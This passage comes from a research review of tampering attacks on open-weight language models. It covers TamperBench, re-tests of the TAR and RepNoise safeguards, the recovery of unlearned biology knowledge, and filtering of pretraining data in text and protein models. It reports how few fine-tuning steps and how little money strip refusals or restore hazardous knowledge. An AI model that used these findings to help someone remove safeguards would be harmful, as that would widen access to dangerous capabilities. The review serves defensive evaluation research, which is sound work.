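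The worst case matters when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, because anyone who wants a harmful version can make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to search for harmful settings, so its risk depends on what usually happens under sensible ones.

TamperBench also reports an average over the malicious kinds of tampering, but each score in that average is the best of many trials. Its benign results are selected the same way, so they don't show whether Guo's or Vishnubhotla's experiment is closer to ordinary practice. This selection also inflates each score somewhat, because the best trial on a test is partly the best by chance.

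### Opposite effects in Llama and Qwen

Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful after tampering than their base versions. Under malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and a highest score of 0.85, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for its base version. In the Llama family, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base versions, especially at 1 billion parameters. The difference was small at 3 and 8 billion.

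The judge's separate ratings suggest that the post-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its ability to follow instructions after losing its refusals. After tampering, it and the base version both refused 10% of requests, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. The post-trained Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base version (15% against 9%) and gave poorer answers. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 11% and 10%. The results for both families provide little evidence that ordinary refusal training resists tampering.

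Small models can look safer for a similar reason. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and that of Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84, yet they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

### Defences under the same tests

After malicious tampering, four of the five defended Llama models had about the same refusal rates as the undefended model. One of the four used CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. CRL lowered the average after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious tampering stayed at 0.85.

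The exception was TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. Other researchers have re-tested TAR and disputed its claimed resistance. The TAR model refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its highest harm score was 0.12 lower. But before tampering, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap came from answers that didn't name a letter, but the score rose only to 24% when a language model graded the answers by content.

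The TamperBench team also applied seven defences themselves, each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the malicious average within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40% to between 7% and 9%, and the malicious average still reached at least 0.70. CTRL's method may not have caused the drop in MMLU-Pro, because plain fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar one.

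Before these tests, the team ran small replications, checking most of their implementations under conditions closer to those in the original papers. T-Vaccine held the harmful-response rate to 7%, better than the 15% its designers reported. SDD protected a model against ten harmful examples, as its paper claims, though the other figures didn't match exactly. RSN-Tune gave no measurable protection against benign fine-tuning, even when the team ran its designers' own code. So some published results hold up in tests like the original ones but fail in harder tests.

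The team then weakened the attack by shortening the training and making only 2% of its examples harmful. They also searched for better settings for two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR. Under this weaker attack, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B both reached a harm score of 0.56 without a defence. Booster lowered the Qwen model's score to 0.07 but the Llama model's only to 0.41. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the simplified TAR lowered the harm score from 0.39 to 0.22. At full strength, the same LoRA attack raised every defended model's score to at least 0.82.

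The weakened test is closer to what a company's fine-tuning service might allow than to what someone can do with a downloaded model.

### Tampering as a way to evaluate unlearning

TamperBench concentrates on refusals and largely leaves out unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added a TAR model released by its designers, for a total of 65 unlearned models. They then tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with five kinds of jailbreak prompt and six kinds of tampering, four of which changed the models' parameters.

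To choose the best checkpoint from each method, they calculated an unlearning score. Let W be accuracy on WMDP biology and U a combined measure of general ability. For the original model M and the unlearned model M′,

score = ( [W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)] ) / [W(M) − W(guessing)]

A score of 1 means that the model's accuracy on WMDP has fallen to chance and that it has lost no other capabilities. The original model scores 0. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for the best checkpoints.

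| Method | Unlearning score | After unlearning | Best jailbreak prompt | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

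The original model scored 70%. Several methods look almost perfect when tested only with jailbreak prompts, but tampering recovered most of the lost accuracy for every method except TAR. The TAR model often produced text that was not fluent, so its resistance has little practical value.

Fine-tuning undid the unlearning in at most 16 steps, with at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. One step on a few dozen texts is very unlikely to teach a model so many answers from scratch, even though some of the texts came from the forget set. Some of the researchers had helped design ELM, RepNoise and LAT, so a bias against those methods is unlikely.

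Che and colleagues propose testing models by tampering with them, even when the parameters stay private. A search for jailbreaks shows only the worst behaviour the testers found, and someone may later find a better prompt. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best jailbreak prompt in 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another attack whose details it kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 models. If a company can't recover a capability by fine-tuning its own model, this suggests that outsiders are unlikely to recover it with a prompt.

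All 65 models started from the same model, and most are successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. This may help explain why three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. The team ran similar experiments on nine refusal-trained versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning was again generally stronger than jailbreak prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one reliably predicts success with the other.

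### Measuring resistance during training

Most tests compare a model before and after tampering. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, but both look the same if testers wait until step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure safety S and capability C every 100 steps and combine them over the whole training period T:

tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

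S is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them prevents a safe but useless model from scoring high. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the training period rather than raw integrals over 500 steps.

Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, ranked first of eleven on the measure with 0.358, and the TAR model ranked last with 0.145. Model size made no clear difference. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.334, higher than both the 0.6-billion-parameter version (0.277) and the 4-billion-parameter version (0.284). Safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during training, so a single measurement could mislead.

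However, the ranking is not a good guide to safeguards. A model with little knowledge of biology gets a high safety score even without a safeguard, and most of the eleven models had never undergone unlearning. Phi-3-mini may rank first only because of what it learned in pretraining. A Llama 3 model defended with LAT scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, but changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, over four times that difference. The two models also started from different versions of Llama. Measuring over time would be more useful with a baseline that received the same training without the safeguard.

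### Larger models

TamperBench reports a few early tests on larger models, with 30 trials each. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. After the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. Size gave no visible protection, even though the larger models had fewer trials, which should if anything have lowered their highest scores.

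The widest range of sizes is in Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also from FAR.AI. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as

E = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous questions answered

The safety gap is E after someone removes the safeguards minus E before. The table gives this gap for biology, calculated from the published figures for models fine-tuned with LoRA on 51 harmful examples. The calculation uses unrounded values of E.

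| Model | WMDP accuracy after | Dangerous questions answered | E before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
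| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap generally grows with model size, though not at every step. In the Llama family, this is partly because larger models know more and partly because they answered more of the questions after fine-tuning. The 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 85% both before and after, so fine-tuning exposed knowledge the model already had. In the Qwen family, much of the growth occurs because the two smallest models already answered about three-quarters of the dangerous questions before fine-tuning, which left few refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

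E is a rough estimate because WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Even a model that guesses on WMDP gets an E of 0.25 if it never refuses. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions. After harmful fine-tuning, answer quality fell from 93% to 70% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 97% to 92% for the largest. Accuracy on WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions, hardly changed, so it did not reveal this decline.

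In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 0% of dangerous biology questions to answering 74% after training on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. Guo's team measured a much lower harmful-response rate, 2.4%, for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, but the two studies used different training settings and measures. Dombrowski's team counted whether the model complied or refused, and a model that has learned to give safe answers to harmful requests may stop refusing without providing anything dangerous.

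Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data in which at most 2% of the examples were harmful. The trend held on average, but Gemma 2 probably showed the reverse. Their StrongREJECT scores for harmful answers are also higher when responses are more specific and convincing, so some of the trend may reflect larger models' greater ability rather than weaker refusals.

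Two studies edited models' parameters without any training. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied one fixed edit to 24 models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that the loss of refusals depended on the particular model, not its size. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were not consistently harder to alter.

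There is little evidence about the most capable open-weight models. None of the 21 models in TamperBench has more than 8 billion parameters, and five are research versions of the same Llama model, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* presents it as a test of leading models. The largest model that any of these projects fine-tuned, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024. Dombrowski's team needed a separate set-up to train it because their toolkit could not handle its size.

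## Independent re-tests of safeguards said to survive further training

A single successful attack can refute the claim that a safeguard resists tampering, if the safeguard's designers said it would stop that kind of attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for such attacks on two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because their designers specified in the papers which attacks each safeguard defends against and what would count as failure.

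Researchers at Princeton University and Google ran the re-test, and none of them had helped design either safeguard. The re-test is less independent of earlier attack research, because Xiangyu Qi and Peter Henderson had worked on the 2023 experiment with ten harmful examples, and Henderson and two others had taken part in Łucki's study of unlearning.

### RepNoise: pushing harmful representations towards noise

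Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only routes around them, so fine-tuning quickly brings them back. RepNoise is their attempt to remove the underlying information from the model's internal activations. Training minimises

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

where α and β are weights. L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it, as in gradient ascent. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The unlearning method RMU also pushes activations towards noise, but at one chosen layer, while RepNoise does so throughout the network.

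Rosati's team applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters). A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but the RepNoise model never scored above 0.13. The protection depended on the noise term, since without it the defended model reached at least 0.70 after 10,000 examples. Extra refusal training gave no protection. The team claimed protection only against harmful data from the same distribution as the data used to build the defence, and acknowledged that high learning rates could still defeat it.

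One of their control results raises doubts about whether RepNoise works by removing information. A model with random parameters, and therefore no prior knowledge, scored between 0.82 and 0.86 after training on the 10,000 examples, because it had learned to imitate harmful text. If RepNoise had only removed knowledge, the defended model should have learned to do the same. The defended model's low score suggests that RepNoise interfered with this kind of training, an effect that could depend on the training details.

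### Five runs in a different order

Qi and colleagues used the model that Rosati's team had released, with the same code, data, training settings and classifier. When they ran the code unchanged, they got the published scores. The code had no randomness and presented the training examples in the same order every time. They then turned on random shuffling and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model, which had scored 0.72 to 0.74 at those rates in the original paper. The published scores were within the range of the new runs.

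Direct replication could not expose a lucky result here, because rerunning a program that has no randomness produces the same result. The weakness appeared only when the team changed something that the original paper had not treated as part of its method.

The team next replaced the original training code with a widely used library, keeping the other conditions almost the same. The attack now worked more consistently, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also found mistakes in the original code. For example, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. To check whether this overlap mattered, they repeated the attack with up to 4,986 new training examples and 699 new test questions, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

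A model protected with RepNoise also largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that He's team had selected in earlier work. This contradicts the designers' claim that RepNoise removes the harmful information, because the harmless examples could not have put it back. It does not contradict their claim of resistance, which covered only harmful data like their own.

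### TAR: rehearsing attacks during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR mainly to protect unlearning. They first train the model to map hazardous text to random activations, which lowers its WMDP score to near chance. They then repeat three steps 750 times:

1. Simulate attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps.
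2. Measure how well the safeguard survives in the attacked versions.
3. Adjust the original model so that the safeguard would survive better, while preserving its other abilities.

If θ stands for the model's parameters, the method minimises

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) gives the parameters after a simulated attack, and E is the average over attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard has survived, L_retain is low when the model's other abilities are intact, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. An exact calculation would have to trace how each parameter of the original model affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack's changes as a fixed addition to θ.

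How well the safeguard held depended on the choice of L_TR. An earlier approach was to maximize the attacker's loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when a model was trained this way, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but was low again in later steps. They instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads hazardous text. With this change, the safeguard eventually held for all 64 steps.

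The first version of their paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests against 28 "adversaries". Most of these were the same kind of fine-tuning with different settings. For biology, 20 of the 28 used the same data set.

### Repeating the attacks on TAR

TAR had lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on WMDP biology from about 71% to 28%. Qi's team repeated three of the original attacks on the released model, five times each. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the re-test, the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%. As with RepNoise, the published results were within the range of the new runs.

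The team then examined why some attacks failed. Fine-tuning the TAR model produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, and they suspected that the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. When they changed the training schedule to avoid this instability, the attack restored most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR's designers had chosen their loss to avoid a defence that works only at the start of an attack, but the released model still seems to have relied partly on such a defence.

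Training on TAR's own retain set, which contains biology texts the model was never supposed to forget, also restored much of the accuracy. The hazardous knowledge must therefore still have been in the model, as Łucki's and Deeb's teams had found for other unlearning methods.

Tamirisa's team had already reported that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke TAR, and the re-test confirmed it. But the team's main result was an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and the other two raised it to 65%, the average would be (26 × 25 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 28%. That looks like almost complete protection, even though an attacker could reach 65% by choosing either of the two methods that work.

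### Prompt formats and damage to the model

The first TAR model that Tamirisa's team released could reveal hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored 24.0% on WMDP biology in the standard test format, and adding a beginning-of-text marker raised this to 39.8%. The score was above 45% when Qi and colleagues used Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or people identify the model's chosen answer from its full response. The standard method compares only the four answer letters, so it missed answers the model gave in sentences.

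A second release fixed this problem but was worse at answering ordinary biology questions. The table compares the undefended model with both releases. All figures are percentages except perplexity, where a higher number means less fluent text.

| | Undefended | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
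| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful responses, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful responses, Qi's 330 requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Tamirisa's team had measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and scores fell about ten points. The test missed most of the damage, because a model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent answer. When asked "What is microbiology?", the second release produced gibberish. Both releases also answered more harmful requests than the original model, so protecting one kind of knowledge had weakened refusals in general.

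### How TAR's designers responded

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the main findings and revised their paper. They traced the prompt problem to the data meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities, which contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and trained the second release.

They also found why their own tests had missed the variation between runs. A software library had replaced the random seeds they set with a default seed, so the test attacks presented the training data in orders already used in TAR's rehearsals. Once they fixed this, results after 1,000 steps varied from run to run, as the re-test had found, but they report consistent resistance for 500 steps against nearly all attacks.

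The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and tests 26 attacks on biology knowledge, most of them 500 steps long and each run with three seeds. On average, the attacks raised the TAR model's score from 28.1% to 35.2%, and raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR's advantage is large on average, but the paper acknowledges that protection against LoRA varies.

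TAR's designers argue that they can patch weaknesses as they find them. In one experiment, they added a short version of a successful attack to the rehearsals, and the score after the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This supports their argument, but it also shows that TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks its designers rehearsed.

They also report that when an attack fails to restore hazardous knowledge, it usually leaves the model with poor general ability. They consider this acceptable because the attacker, not the defender, is responsible for keeping the model useful after an attack. However, an honest user whose data happen to include some of the unlearned material could also end up with a damaged model. Fine-tuning on economics texts did not cause this problem, and it raised the model's economics score by 5 points and its WMDP biology score by only 2.

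For refusals, TAR had less effect even in its designers' own tests. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks on the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RepNoise did no better than ordinary refusal training in the same comparison, with an attack success rate of 74.5%, although the RepNoise model was based on Llama 2.

### Limiting the claim

Qi and colleagues advise designers to repeat every attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, since attackers can choose their own seeds. They also recommend testing several prompt formats, checking a wide range of abilities, and training on unrelated data before claiming that a model has unlearned something.

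They also recommend using well-tested software for the attacks, because a poorly written attack makes a defence look strong. This helps, but even widely used software can have faults. The one that hid TAR's variation was in a popular library from Hugging Face, the company whose training software Qi's team used for their own version of the attacks.

More broadly, they advise claiming protection only against a stated threat, and they compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. A designer could similarly claim that a safeguard survives 500 steps of a certain kind of fine-tuning, or that it protects against accidental damage from harmless data. Other researchers could test either claim, and both could be useful even if a determined attacker can still remove the safeguard.

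### What other outside tests have found

In her 2025 MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Sarah Zhang also found that TAR's protection is inconsistent. Models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some starting conditions and failed from others. Her work, done at a different university from the re-test, supports its main finding about TAR.

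Che's tampering tests seem more favourable to TAR, since the best attack raised its WMDP biology score to only 36%. But the fine-tuning attacks in those tests undid other methods within 16 steps, while the attacks in the re-test ran for 1,000. TAR may withstand short attacks but fail against longer ones, which would be consistent with its designers' revised claim.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also gives the figure of several hundred steps. *TamperBench* cites this review on the gap between designers' claims and the best result in outside tests. The review's authors include Henderson as well as Frank Rudzicz, who worked on RepNoise, and Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR, so people from both sides of the dispute have endorsed this assessment.

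The gap is hard to measure because the review gives designers' results in training examples and outsiders' results in steps. Each training step processes a batch of examples, and batch sizes vary. RepNoise's designers used batches of four, so their 10,000 examples took 2,500 steps. Most of the attacks in the revised TAR paper used batches of 64, so 500 steps processed 32,000 examples. Several hundred steps can therefore involve more data than the "tens of thousands of examples" designers report. The two versions of the TAR paper are easier to compare because both count steps. The claim fell from 5,000 steps to hundreds after the outside test.

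Neither unit is a good measure of the cost to an attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data.

Outside tests of other defences have so far been only somewhat encouraging. Booster succeeded in *TamperBench*, for example, but against a much weakened attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that defences built in before a model's release may share limits against attackers who adapt to them. Kuo and colleagues found that some defences, including TAR, can also fail without any fine-tuning.

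## Models that never saw the hazardous material

Further training may restore unlearned knowledge quickly because unlearning had only hidden it, or because a capable model learns such material quickly anyway. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the material can help distinguish these explanations. If unlearning only hides knowledge, the model that never saw the material should need far more training to reach the same score. Training on harmless text, which can restore an unlearned model's knowledge, should not give that knowledge to a model that never had it.

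Developers can make such a model by data filtering, which removes documents on a subject before pretraining begins.

### How the Deep Ignorance models were made

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on filtered data and one on the full unfiltered dataset. They work at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

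The filter has two steps. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from hazardous biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to the second step, a classifier that judges the text as a whole. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and drops everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final training stage. The "weak" filter uses the classifier in that final training stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. In tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

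The filtered models were trained on as many tokens as the others, 550 billion. The table shows the models' accuracy before any retraining. Random guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, 868 sounder questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

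The filtered models did no better than guessing on the second test, in which the model cannot compare the four answers. Their higher scores on the first test could come from remaining shortcuts or from some real knowledge. Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the gap between the models, because the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one both gained about two points when the team trained them on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice documents.

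However, the unfiltered model is a modest baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher, at 64.6%, on the same 868 questions. Filtering lowered the score by only eight or nine points, so retraining had to restore only that much to match the unfiltered model.

### Retraining the filtered and the unlearned models

The team then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method, listed as representation rerouting in Che's tests, had the highest unlearning score there. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. The comparison covers circuit breaking with and without LAT, but not RMU. The team left out TAR because they considered it too expensive and delicate.

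These papers can teach the answers to any model, so the filtered models were learning something new. A second experiment is better evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. The team fine-tuned the same models on encyclopaedia text with no hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change, so the model with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge.

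However, altering the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not when the models rated each answer separately. The team suspects that the alteration led the models to use general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### When the prompt supplies the information

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt. Researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, because that method disrupts how a model processes the subject.

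The two safeguards therefore complement each other, and a model with both resisted several attacks better than a model with either alone. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

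### Repeats with other subjects

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report a conceptual replication that used medical knowledge in place of hazardous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two filters. One removed whole medical documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and the other removed only the medical tokens within documents. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

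At the largest model size, undoing the removal of medical tokens from the training data took 13 times as many tokens of further training as undoing RMU unlearning. Undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Filtering again withstood further training better than unlearning did, but its advantage was far smaller with document removal, the method most like the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

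The way recovery is measured may explain part of it. A model predicts medical papers better once it has learned their style, and the unfiltered model that set the target was not retrained on them. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by giving their original model the same retraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same kind of target, and its filtered model with a billion parameters reached it after only 100,000 tokens. That is about the length of a short novel and can't contain much medicine, so much of the apparent recovery was probably the model learning style.

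Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model can be made to resist relearning more than one trained only on filtered data. They filtered the data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, applied gradient ascent to some of the removed medical documents. The resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to reach the target, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the method may instead obstruct learning, as RepNoise seems to do.

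*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, in models with 800 million parameters. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed an unlearning method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly, but models pretrained on filtered data resisted the fine-tuning much better. In further runs with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models were more resistant. Part of that trend comes from the design, because larger models were pretrained for longer while the retraining set stayed the same.

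Rathi and Radford's paper and Roland's paper both have authors at Anthropic, so they are not fully independent of each other, but neither shares an author with *Deep Ignorance*. Together they support its main finding with new models, filters and subjects, but they do not establish how large the advantage is. Neither team retrained the models that O'Brien's team released, which would have been closer to a direct replication.

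### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They train by guessing hidden amino acids, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on these models. The team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

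The models share the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. The narrowest of four filters removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the database. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on 31 sets of viral measurements, but barely changed it on 186 non-viral sets. The loss on viruses grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on them. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden amino acids, and they were the only family for which the team could be confident that its mutation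 predictions had worsened.

The team then fine-tuned each filtered model on the missing sequences until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the computation this took, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), for models trained with the widest filter.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
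| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case would cost only $47 to $79 in rented computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest resources and the right data. They trained each model only once, so the exact differences between model sizes are uncertain.

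### Why the verdicts differ

*Deep Ignorance* calls filtering tamper-resistant and the protein study calls it not durable, yet their measurements are closer than this suggests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 3-billion-parameter protein model needed about

14 × 10¹⁸ / (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

at the lower end of its range, and about 1.3 billion at the upper end. That is more than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, although an amino acid and a piece of a word are hardly equivalent units. The costs are also similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full retraining run on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50.

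Much of the disagreement is about what to compare filtering with. O'Brien's team compared it with safeguards added after pretraining, which fail much sooner. Maiwald's team asked whether an attacker could afford to undo it. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The protein study had no unlearned models, so it provides little evidence about whether unlearning hides knowledge. Its filtered models recovered by training on the sequences they had missed, which could happen without any hidden knowledge.

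A more substantial difference is that most of the relevant viral sequences are public, whereas O'Brien's team expects data to be the main obstacle for text. The team notes that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. But its own experiment used a ready-made collection of papers, so it did not measure how much having to collect the data would slow anyone down.

Protein models can also rebuild part of the missing ability from permitted data. When Maiwald's team trained the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so knowledge of viruses still mattered. There was less transfer between viral families in pretraining, where removing some families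 did little damage to performance on the others. This suggests that the models had learned each family largely from its own sequences.

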